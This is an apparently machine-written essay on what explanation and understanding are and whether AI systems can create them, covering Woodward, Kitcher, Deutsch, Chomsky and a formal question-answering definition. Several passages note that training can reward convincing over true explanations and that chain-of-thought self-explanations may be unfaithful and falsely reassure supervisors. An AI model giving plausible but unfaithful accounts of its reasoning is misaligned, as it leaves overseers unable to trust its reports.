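# Whether artificial agents can create and understand explanations, and what follows for AI safety

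## What it means to explain something and to understand an explanation

An explanation is an account of why or how something is so, as opposed to a statement that it is so or will be so. Philosophers of science have for decades used a flagpole to illustrate the difference. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan θ, so a ten-metre pole with the sun at 30 degrees casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. Anyone who knows the shadow's length and the angle can use the same equation to calculate the pole's height just as exactly, but the shadow does not explain the height. The pole is ten metres tall because somebody made it that tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs the flagpole with the barometer, because a falling barometer reading helps people predict the weather but does not explain it.

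An agent (a person, an animal or a machine) can therefore predict perfectly without explaining anything. Philosophers have given several accounts of what the agent must add to a prediction to explain something, and the flagpole example is a fair test of each.

### Laws, causes and unification

Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s to the 1960s set the terms of the modern debate, held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws. On his account, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs to be valid. A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, is deriving the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event was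 to be expected. When the laws are only statistical, he required only that the premises make the event highly probable.

But the backward calculation of the flagpole's height meets all of these conditions. So does an argument Wesley Salmon made up in 1971: all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises can be true and the logic is valid, but the pills are not why he fails to get pregnant. Salmon concluded that explanations must cite causes, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents alongside its rivals. On his view, the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height because the shadow does not cause the pole to be that tall.

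That only helps if we can say what a cause is. Salmon first tried a statistical approach, in which a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. This correctly makes the pills irrelevant for John Jones, whose chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them, but it does not identify causes in general. If B causes both A and C, the pattern of dependence among the three is the same as if A caused B and B caused C. Even a complete record of correlations can therefore leave open what causes what, which matters for any system that learns from recorded data.

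James Woodward defines causes by what happens when someone interferes. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability, where an intervention is a clean experimental change that could affect E only through C. For example, a pole's height causes the length of its shadow because a taller pole casts a longer shadow, while lengthening the shadow some other way, such as by sloping the ground away from the pole, doesn't change the pole's height. On this view, an explanation has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. One can use Coulomb's law, the wire's shape and the distribution of charge to calculate the strength of the field, and also to calculate what the field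 would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because changing it would not change the field.

Woodward's account allows for better and worse explanations and does not require strict laws. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far one stretches it, holds over a modest range of stretches and fails when the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, so it supports answers to more questions. Critics object that if more answers make a better explanation, the most detailed physical description should always beat a simpler, higher-level one, which is not how scientists usually judge explanations. Woodward has replied, and the debate continues.

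A different tradition ties explanation to unification. For Philip Kitcher, science explains by reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many facts, which leaves fewer facts that people must accept as brute. He uses this account to argue that a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. We already derive the sizes of things (poles, mountains, stars) from how they came about and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions, and using it instead of the first would lose us most of the ones we have, since many objects cast no usable shadow. Either way, our picture of the world would be less unified.

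This works for flagpoles but not obviously for planets. Barnes pointed out in 1992 that Newtonian mechanics lets one derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones, using the same laws and the same sorts of premises. The two sets of derivations are equally unified, but we take the present to explain the future and not the reverse. One could accept that neither direction is privileged at the level of fundamental physics, but Kitcher did not want to.

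In writing about AI, unification often appears as compression, the idea that to explain is to replace a long description with a short one that covers the same facts. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the growth of human understanding as the development of highly compressed models based on causes, as in the path from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. This account asks for both compression and causes, and both are necessary if Barnes is right.

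Bas van Fraassen doubted that any general relation makes something an explanation. In his example, someone builds a tower to the height that will cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. He concluded that what counts as an explanation depends on the question and on the interests of whoever asks it. Kitcher and Salmon gave the good reply that the builder's wish for a shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. Our interests can settle which question we ask without settling whether an answer explains.

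None of these accounts has won general acceptance, and there are others, such as the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a good explanation is hard to vary. Woodward's account has a practical advantage for judging a machine, because one can ask the machine what-if questions and check the answers. It is harder to apply to mathematics. A proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing the reader why, but nobody can intervene on a prime number to find out what would change. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are explanations without causes and what these have in common with causal ones, and anyone who says that a machine has explained a theorem is assuming that non-causal explanations exist.

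### Kinds of understanding

Explanatory understanding is a grasp of why something is so, and an agent shows it by answering new questions about what would happen if things were different. Possessing an explanation is not enough. Bradford Skow observes that someone can know that the litmus paper turned red because it went into acid and still not understand why it turned red. Alison Hills makes a similar point about morality. Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. Such a person lacks the ability to use the connection, for example to draw new inferences from it. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate which changes in one part will affect the others.

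The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a reasonable objection that Skow's standard is too demanding. I seem to understand that my eyes are watering because I am chopping onions, even if I know nothing about the chemistry. The natural conclusion is that understanding comes in degrees, and that knowing the onions are responsible gives me a little of it. People's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much they understand. In the psychologist Frank Keil's work, people often thought they understood how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, and were often badly wrong.

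People also use "understanding" in two other senses. Philosophers call the understanding of a whole subject objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of understanding politics, which it takes from Jonathan Kvanvig. A person has objectual understanding when she sees how the parts of a subject fit together, so one correct answer to a "why" question is weak evidence for it. Practical understanding is understanding how to do or use something, such as how to assemble a piece of furniture.

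Practical understanding can come well before explanation. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, points to evidence that ecologists often acquire the skills of a method before anyone has made the method explicit. He also argues that practical understanding requires a skill that the agent has learned and can use deliberately, and that no current or near-future algorithm has it. Whether or not he is right, this question is separate from whether a system can explain why something is so, because a machine could use a tool well without knowing why the tool works.

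### How people explain things to each other

Philosophers' examples of explanation tend to come from physics, but most explanations do not. The explanations people want from a machine, such as why it refused a loan, are closer to the ones people give each other in conversation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other.

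His central finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. For example, "because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving the door shut, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. To say why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, the explainer can mention the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stingers.

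People also select one or two causes from very many, with some bias, and rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They prefer causes to probabilities, and find it unsatisfying to hear that most cases like theirs turn out the same way unless they also hear why. When explaining something, they leave out what they believe the listener already knows. Miller complained that AI research at the time mostly extracted causes from a system and displayed them, which is only part of explaining.

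He himself noticed that an explainer who fits an account to a listener may start to choose whatever the listener will accept. Persuading somebody that a decision was correct is a different goal from telling them what produced it. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and it need not mention the actual process. The text of a smooth, well-chosen, contrastive answer does not guarantee that the answer is true.

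### Three abilities

The question of whether AI systems can explain things covers three abilities that are better considered separately. The first is creating a new explanation of something in the world. The second is understanding an explanation that someone else supplies. The third is self-explanation, an agent's account of why it gave an answer or took an action. A self-explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour.

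People can easily understand explanations they could not have created. Every year, physics students follow Newton's account of the orbits, though hardly any of them would have thought of it. The philosopher Charles Peirce gave a well-known form for reasoning towards an explanation: we observe a surprising fact; if A were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. One can write this down only after thinking of A, which is the hard part.

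It is not obvious whether an agent could create an explanation without understanding it. A program that rapidly recombines scientific phrases and keeps whatever passes an automatic check might eventually print a true and new explanation, yet be very bad at saying what would follow if the facts were a little different. If this doesn't count as creating, then we cannot tell from the printed explanation alone whether the program created it. We also need evidence about how the program arrived at it or what it can do next.

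Self-explanation is about the agent's own workings, so an agent can succeed at it while failing at the other two, or the reverse. Philosophers often cite the chicken-sexer, who sorts chicks reliably but cannot say on what grounds. Conversely, suppose Miller's image-labelling program correctly reports that it chose "spider" because it counted eight legs. It has explained itself faithfully without understanding why spiders have eight legs. An agent might also explain spider anatomy correctly but give a false account of how it labelled the picture.

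### Language models

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, which developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions improve, and the network picks up things about the world because they help with prediction. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 researchers in the field split almost evenly (51 to 49 per cent) on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

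Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding good answers, which is called reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them, for example on whether the program ran, the sum is right or the reader liked the answer. Training adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on how an explanation reads, a true explanation and a merely convincing one can get the same reward.

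Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. The chain of thought looks like a self-explanation, but experiments are needed to test whether it is faithful, since the same words could appear whether or not they influenced the answer.

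This matters for safety because people increasingly rely on AI systems, and one way to keep a system under control is to ask it for its reasons. A supervisor can use faithful self-explanations to catch a bad plan or a mistaken assumption before it does damage, but explanations that are only plausible may falsely reassure the supervisor. A system that understands why its instructions exist may cope better with situations its designers didn't anticipate than one that has only learned which responses go with which requests. A system that can create new explanations might also discover things its supervisors do not know, including things about the supervision itself.

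## Philosophical arguments about which agents can explain

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, has an unusually ambitious argument about which agents can create explanations. He thinks that people can, that animals and present-day computer programs cannot, and that a program could if anyone knew how to write it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can derive an explanation from data. People guess explanations and then criticise their guesses.
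2. Criticism makes progress only when the guesses are hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change their details without spoiling their account of the facts.
3. An agent that can create explanations in this way can create any explanation that can be created. There is no partial version of the ability.
4. A program that only fits data, or only pursues a goal that its designers fixed, does not guess and criticise in this way, so it lacks the ability altogether.

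The claims get harder to defend further down the list, and one can accept the first two without the others.

### Guessing and fitting

*The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), starts with the stars, which look like cold dots to the naked eye. To explain the dots as distant white-hot spheres, someone first had to think of such spheres, and then say why they look small and do not fall down. For thousands of years most careful observers believed that the stars were lights fixed to a hollow sphere around the Earth, and more nights of watching would not have corrected them.

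He argues against induction, the idea that people obtain general theories by extrapolating from repeated experience. By the end of 1999 he had seen thousands of calendars with years beginning with 19, and none with a year beginning with 20. He still expected the change at midnight on 31 December, because he knew how calendars work. Even counting repetitions requires some theory. We don't conclude that the sun failed to rise on a cloudy morning, and we don't count a sunrise twice when we also see it in a mirror. In his view, data are mainly useful for choosing between theories that people have already guessed.

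He uses a conjuring trick to separate prediction from explanation. Someone who has watched the cups-and-balls trick many times can always predict correctly that the cups will turn out to be empty, without knowing how the trick works. Their memory of past shows would not help them work out whether the conjurer could use lighted candles instead of balls, but someone who knew the method could answer. Woodward uses the same kind of what-if question to distinguish explanations, and one could ask a machine such a question.

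In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet "Creative Blocks"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objects that Deutsch's calendar example imagines statistical methods working on tiny data sets. A program that has seen only years beginning with 19 will predict another 19. But people learn from an enormous amount of language, images and sound, of which the calendar is a small part, and a theory that covers all of it will also predict the 20. Another contributor replies that the size of the data set doesn't matter, since recording the year every second instead of every day would not help anyone predict the change from 1999 to 2000. Both are right, because a larger data set is useful for its variety. Records of how people count, in any setting, would help more than a billion extra readings of the same calendar, which would add nothing.

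Deutsch says that creating the covering theory takes creativity. He also says that people make theories by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas". If so, language models can't be disqualified merely because they recombine what was in their training text, as critics often say they do. Any difference between people and the models must lie in how they choose among the combinations, and Deutsch adds that people rearrange ideas with the intention of improving them.

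One LessWrong contributor concludes that creativity is just search, which means generating hypotheses, working out what they imply, and discarding those that conflict with the evidence. Another replies that this is true but uninformative, like saying that dark matter is just physics. There are too many possible hypotheses to try them all, so a searcher needs a way to tell which poor ideas are closer to a good one, and at the time of that discussion nobody knew how to program this for scientific concepts. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, also describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas, but insists that the search has no fixed objective, because people revise what they are looking for as they go.

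Deutsch's case against induction is also less complete than he suggests. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* calls the book's treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature" and recommends other introductions to the philosophy of science. His case still supports a narrower but important point, that fitting the data already in hand does not by itself pick out an explanation.

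### The seasons

Deutsch's best-known example, a Greek myth about winter, shows why. Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter negotiates her release, but Persephone has eaten a magic seed that compels her to return to Hades once a year. While she is away, Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. This explanation of winter is testable. If Demeter's grief cools the whole world, winter must come everywhere at once, which a trip to Australia during the Greek winter would refute.

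Deutsch argues that the refutation would have taught the Greeks very little, because they could easily have repaired the myth. Perhaps Demeter banishes warmth from her surroundings and it goes south. The details are just as easy to change when nothing needs repairing. In his alternative version, Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by filling the underworld with cold air, which pushes its hot air up into our world as summer. This version fits the same observations, though its account of what happens is nearly the opposite. In the Norse version, the god Freyr fights the forces of cold, and the Earth is warm whenever he is winning. Without the parts that could easily be replaced, all the versions reduce to "the gods did it".

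The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth spins on an axis that leans about 23.4 degrees from upright relative to its orbit, and that keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the sun. Nobody can adjust this theory to suit the weather in one country without getting something else wrong. At 50 degrees north, the midday sun stands 90 − 50 + 23.4 = 63.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 90 − 50 − 23.4 = 16.6 degrees at midwinter. The sunlight falling on each square metre of level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, which is 0.89 at midsummer and 0.29 at midwinter, so the ground gets about three times as much at noon in midsummer. If someone changed the theory's tilt to 10 degrees to make the winters milder, the ratio would drop to about 1.5, but the theory would then put the midday sun at the wrong height almost all year. It would also predict that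 the midnight sun is visible only from 80 degrees north, when it is actually visible from about 66.6. The seasons at 50 degrees south would still be six months out of step with those at 50 degrees north.

Because the explanation depends on its details, the axial tilt theory has what Deutsch calls reach, meaning that it solves problems nobody had in mind when they thought of it. He imagines an ancient astronomer who knows nothing of the world south of Ethiopia or north of the Shetland Islands. The astronomer can work out from the tilt alone that the seasons are reversed somewhere far to the south. If he dislikes this prediction, he can amend the theory to say that the seasons follow the axial tilt in the known world but come at the same dates as at home everywhere else. The amended theory fits all his observations, but it is no longer an explanation because it no longer includes the claim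 that the tilt causes the seasons.

Greek temperature records alone would give a program no basis for preferring the Earth's tilt to the amended myth. It should prefer neither, because "January is cold" is shorter than both and fits the temperatures equally well. If the data also included the height of the midday sun and the length of the day at many latitudes, one angle and some geometry would describe all of it more briefly than a separate rule for each. So a system that prefers short descriptions of varied data has some tendency to favour the explanation, which is more than Deutsch allows. The geometry must still be among the ideas that the system considers.

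### Measuring whether an explanation is hard to vary

There is no agreed way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. A contributor to *The Worldview of David Deutsch*, another LessWrong discussion, argues that a hard-to-vary explanation is just one with no redundant parts. On this view, the criterion is a version of Occam's razor (the advice to prefer simpler theories), and a more subjective one than counting the length of a computer program. In *David Deutsch*, a discussion of his talk on the same idea, another commenter takes "hard to vary" to mean "lacking unnecessary details", and someone replies that this is wrong. "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details, yet people can make it fit any behaviour. Deutsch would agree that lacking unnecessary details is not enough, since "Demeter did it" is simple too.

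Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary is different from simplicity, but the harder problem is deciding what counts as a variation. If a program fits a polynomial of degree nine exactly through ten measurements, no other such polynomial passes through all ten points, and changing any one coefficient would make the curve miss at least one of them. If only changes to the coefficients count as variations, the curve is as hard to vary as a theory could be, yet it explains nothing. Deutsch can reply that the curve makes no claim about what is really there, and that many other kinds of curve pass through the same points. Both points are fair, but they mean that an explanation has to be compared with rivals of a different form. Somebody has to think of those rivals and decide which ones to count, so a judge with little imagination will find many explanations hard to vary.

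The criterion is also limited as a way to judge agents, because it tests an explanation without showing who created it. The axial-tilt theory of the seasons is just as hard to vary when a parrot recites it. A machine that prints a good explanation might have created it, found it in its training text, or put it together from a paper that the judge hasn't read.

### Universal or absent

Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that no part of reality is inherently beyond their understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, also from LessWrong, quotes the relevant passages of the book. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the limit is one of speed or memory, people can get round it with computers, as they have long done with pencil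 and paper. If the limit is of some other kind, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation people could ever grasp, which Deutsch regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that a human brain, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. People can in principle add speed and memory, using the same technology that would make a rival mind faster. He adds that if mathematical insight or love required special hardware, an artificial device could replace it by sending the same signals to the rest of the brain.

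Even if the brain is a universal computer, that is a fact about its hardware. Every laptop is a universal computer in the same sense, and Deutsch does not think that laptops explain anything. Explaining depends on the program, and the fact that a brain could run any program doesn't show that the program it does run can create or understand every explanation. A LessWrong contributor says that at nursery school he could have learned to carry out each step of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that computers use, without any idea why he was doing it. Another exchange in the same discussion leads to the conclusion that, because computing doesn't require understanding, the universality of computation gives us no strong reason to believe in the universality of explanation.

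Deutsch also argues that anyone who says something is beyond human understanding should explain why, as mathematicians do when they prove that a proposition is undecidable. This is a reasonable demand, but the same limit on our understanding may also prevent us from explaining why. When Patel asked what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it is a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

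The claim that the ability comes all at once is weaker still, as he acknowledges. In the book he writes, "My guess is that every AI is a person: a general-purpose explainer," where "AI" means a machine that really thinks. He allows that there may be levels in between, but tentatively assumes there are none because the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together in humans, a single case that nobody observed.

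Patel's counterexample is a cat that wants to get through a closed door. It climbs onto a worktop and jumps at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. This looks like a conjecture about the handle followed by a test, and if it is, the cat has a limited kind of creativity. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for moving around in unfamiliar places. He argues that a wolf finding its way through unfamiliar trees isn't being creative either, because another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. But doing the same thing in the same circumstances cannot show that a program is uncreative. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch says that we lose nothing by assuming that a thinking machine's program is deterministic, and two copies of a deterministic thinker would also do the same thing. His better reply is that a cat can jump at the handle but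 cannot tell a story about it. This identifies an ability that cats lack, but it doesn't show that they have no creativity at all.

Patel also cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that so large a group cannot all have defective brains. They lack knowledge, and often the wish to acquire it, but could learn, as his own relatives learned new languages after they were forced to migrate. He may well be right, but then failing a task, even repeatedly, is no evidence that someone lacks the universal ability. A language model's failures could be explained in the same way. If Deutsch is confident that present-day programs are not explainers at all, his reason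 has to be how they work.

### Whether training rules out explanation

Deutsch distinguishes ordinary AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can think in every way that people can. Chess programs are his example of ordinary AI. He argues that every improvement in them since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's search to the moves most likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could play chess too, but it could also decide halfway through to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent another game. Bayesian updating, in which a program adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, isn't enough for AGI either, because it can choose among the hypotheses the program already has but can't produce a new one.

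In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay in the magazine Aeon, Deutsch calls the ability that sets human brains apart "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". He wrote the same year, in an article on the Oxford Martin School website, that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. A summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, states that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

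These statements predate today's language models, but the argument easily extends to them. Developers train a language model to predict text, then usually reward it for good answers. Both are fixed objectives of the kind that Deutsch says will never produce a thinker.

Evolution is the obvious counterexample. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not that involves explanation, and it still produced people. Deutsch accepts this, and argues that the pressure on our ancestors' brains came from the benefits of copying existing culture faithfully, with little or no contribution from innovation. So by his own account, selection for imitation produced creative minds. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of "Creative Blocks" made a similar point about evolution and the Turing test. Deutsch objects that evolving an AGI in a virtual world would be monstrously cruel,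 but that isn't an argument that it would fail. The training objective therefore doesn't determine what the trained system can do. A network might predict text by memorising phrases or by working out something about what the text describes, and the same training rewards both.

Deutsch could reply that whatever a program appears to discover, its designers supplied the idea. He made this argument to Patel about a machine that makes a fortune by finding complicated trades, saying that the valuable idea was the inventor's idea of how to search for them. Patel answered that this fits the hand-built chess programs of the 1990s better than AlphaZero, a later program that began as an almost blank neural network. Its designers gave it the rules, and it learned to play well without being told what good play was. Deutsch accepted that this could work for chess but denied that it could work for an economy,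 where most value comes from ideas such as the smartphone. The disagreement is therefore about how open-ended the task is. Even the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 don't settle it, because people can state the goal of a proof in advance, as they can with checkmate.

Deutsch's position has a more basic difficulty. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) takes its title from a test in *The Beginning of Infinity* for anyone who claims to have explained a computational task. Deutsch applies the test to creativity and says that nobody understands how creativity works. If so, nobody can show from the design of a large trained network that it lacks creativity. We can still doubt that it is creative, but we have to judge by what it produces, much as an alchemist with no theory of chemistry could examine what he had made and tell that it was not gold.

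### Description, prediction and explanation

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the philosopher Jeffrey Watumull, who works on AI, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (New York Times, March 2023). They ask the reader to imagine letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" describes what happened. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, or the curvature of space-time. They argue that ChatGPT and similar programs are limited to description and prediction, and cannot tell the possible from the impossible. Human children, they say, can acquire only certain kinds of language, while these programs learn languages humans cannot acquire just as well as those they can. Similarly, they say, a program that learns only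 which sentences are probable can learn that the Earth is flat as readily as that it is round.

The distinction between the three kinds of statement is sound, but it is hard to use as a test of a machine. A language model can easily write "the apple would not have fallen but for gravity", since plenty of people have written sentences like it. Chomsky and his colleagues therefore need another reason to say that the model doesn't mean it, and the reason they give is how the model learned. But a student who learned about gravity from a book also got the sentence from someone else. We find out whether the student has understood by asking new questions, such as what would happen if the apple were on the moon or in a falling lift. If a model keeps answering such questions correctly as they get stranger, it becomes hard to distinguish the claim that it can only predict from the claim that it can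 explain. If it fails as soon as the wording is unfamiliar, Chomsky and his colleagues have a point, but their essay does not establish which will happen.

### The quantum gravity test

In 2025 Deutsch discussed a much more demanding test with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In a proposal quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it chose that one, yet still looked like an ordinary language model producing text. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

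In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story" and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". He adds that science likewise begins when somebody sees a problem.

This adds to the "hard to vary" criterion. A correct theory of quantum gravity would have to be hard to vary, since it would have to agree with everything physicists already know from general relativity and quantum theory. It would also be new, so the model couldn't have copied it. The story of how the model reached the theory connects the theory to the agent. It might show that the model noticed a conflict between two ideas, tried a solution, saw why it failed and changed direction, which is guessing and criticising in Deutsch's sense. If the model also chose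 the problem, no user supplied the objective.

The story is the weak part of the test because it is a self-explanation, which may not be faithful. Language models learn from many accounts of how scientists made their discoveries, so a model could write a moving history of its struggles that had little to do with the computation that produced the theory. Dated records of the work, such as drafts and abandoned attempts, would be better evidence than a history written afterwards. Choosing the problem is also less decisive than it sounds, since many doctoral students think well about problems their supervisors gave them.

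Windows Central objects that solving quantum gravity would not show that GPT-8 had mastered a wide range of subjects. This hardly matters on Deutsch's view that an agent that can create one deep explanation can create them all, but it is a serious objection if the ability comes in degrees. On either view, only a pass would be informative. Failing the test would not show that a machine lacks the ability, because no human has passed it either.

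Deutsch also thinks developers cannot turn the test into a training target. He argued in 2019 that an AGI has no fixed criterion for a successful output, that it might refuse to show what it can do, and that using a Turing test would require a judge who can already think. He expects we will know an AGI when we see one, but that recognizing one will not help anyone build it.

### Judging by ability

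Ability-based accounts of understanding, such as Hills's, require only that an agent can do certain things with an explanation. The agent doesn't need to have created the explanation or picked the problem, or to be able to explain everything else. Someone can understand the seasons without understanding inflation, and so can a machine if it passes the same tests.

Stuart thinks this requires too little, at least for practical understanding. In his view, the agent must have learned a skill, be able to use it deliberately, and be responsible for having it. He concludes that AI systems can increase scientists' practical understanding, as tools or even as collaborators, while having none themselves. For example, a chemist might use a program's suggestions to become better at designing molecules.

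Stuart's conclusion depends heavily on responsibility. A language model learns to do particular tasks, and we can at least investigate whether it controls when to use what it has learned. But no list of its correct answers could settle whether it deserves credit for having learned. We can agree with Stuart about credit and still want to know whether the system can answer the chemist's next question, which matters more for most purposes.

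Mitchell and Krakauer's survey describes three positions on whether language models understand. Some researchers take the models' performance across many tasks as a sign of real, if incomplete, understanding. Others say that a system with no experience or causal model of the world can only be fluent, however well it scores. A third position, to which Mitchell and Krakauer are sympathetic, is that large networks may have a different kind of understanding from ours, based on an enormous store of statistical relationships. Such networks would do best on problems where a huge amount of knowledge has been recorded, while people would do best where there is little data but a strong causal mechanism.

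The third position avoids a dispute over the word "understanding", but it risks counting any useful prediction as a kind of understanding. We can avoid this by testing whether people and networks alike can predict the effects of a change they have not seen before. A network that can do this passes the test, even if it uses a method no person would. If it succeeds only on cases close to those in its training data, it is like the spectator who can predict the end of the conjuring trick, and calling this "a different kind of understanding" overstates its ability.

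The proposed criteria ask for different things, and it is easier to test for some of them from outside than for others.

| Criterion | What it requires | What would count as passing | Can someone test it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to vary (Deutsch) | An explanation whose details all do some work | Serious attempts to change the details spoil its account of the facts | Partly. People can look for rival versions, but there is no agreed measure, and the text doesn't show who created it |
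| Universality (Deutsch) | The ability to create any explanation that can be created | No finite set of tasks would be enough | No. Success on some problems leaves others untried, and a universal explainer might fail or refuse |
| A chosen problem and its story (Altman's proposal, which Deutsch accepted) | A deep new explanation, with the agent's account of why and how it found it | A correct theory of quantum gravity and a true history of the work | Partly. Physicists can check the theory, but checking the story takes records or evidence from inside the system |
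| Causal explanation (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull) | A cause, and a claim about what would have happened without it | Separating possible from impossible cases, as well as likely from unlikely ones | Partly. Anyone can check the answers, but familiar ones may come from the training text |
| What-if questions (Woodward) | A grasp of how the outcome depends on its causes | Correct answers about changes that the agent has not met before | Yes, where the questions are new and someone can check the answers |
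| Practical understanding (Stuart) | Skills that the agent controls and is responsible for having | Deliberate, successful use of a learned skill for which the agent deserves credit | Only the performance. Responsibility is a matter of interpretation |
| A compressed causal model (Mitchell and Krakauer) | A short internal account of causes that covers many facts | Success on unfamiliar cases because of that account | Partly. Success on such cases is indirect evidence, and finding the model means looking inside |

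## Formal definitions and theorems

Anyone who tests an agent with new what-if questions must decide how many to ask and how many bad answers to allow. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) builds these decisions into a definition of understanding. Other formal work defines what counts as an explanation for a particular listener, or proves what a sufficiently capable agent must have learned. These definitions and theorems are exact, but each assumes something that philosophers dispute.

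### Understanding as answering questions

Nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham identify each such subject with a set of questions. A domain has four parts, (Q, Δ, A, S). Q is the set of questions, and Δ is a probability distribution over them, so that some can come up more often than others. A is the set of possible answers, including "I don't know", and S is a rule that scores each answer from 0 to 1. They call an answer that scores 0 ridiculous. An agent whose answer to question q is ans(q) understands the domain if, for a random q from Δ:

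- its average score is high enough, E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG, where PG is a passing grade such as 0.7; and
- it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, P[S(q, ans(q)) = 0] ≤ RID, where RID is a tiny number such as 0.001.

"I don't know" is a ridiculous answer to "what is 1 + 1?" but an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem.

An examiner can't ask every question about arithmetic, so they have to ask a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an agent's average score ŝ on n independent questions differs from its true average s by ε or more: P(|ŝ − s| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that probability to at most δ, the examiner needs n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). An estimate within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence has ε = δ = 0.05, so it takes 3.689/0.005, or about 738, questions. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so 738 questions are enough even if there are infinitely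 many to choose from.

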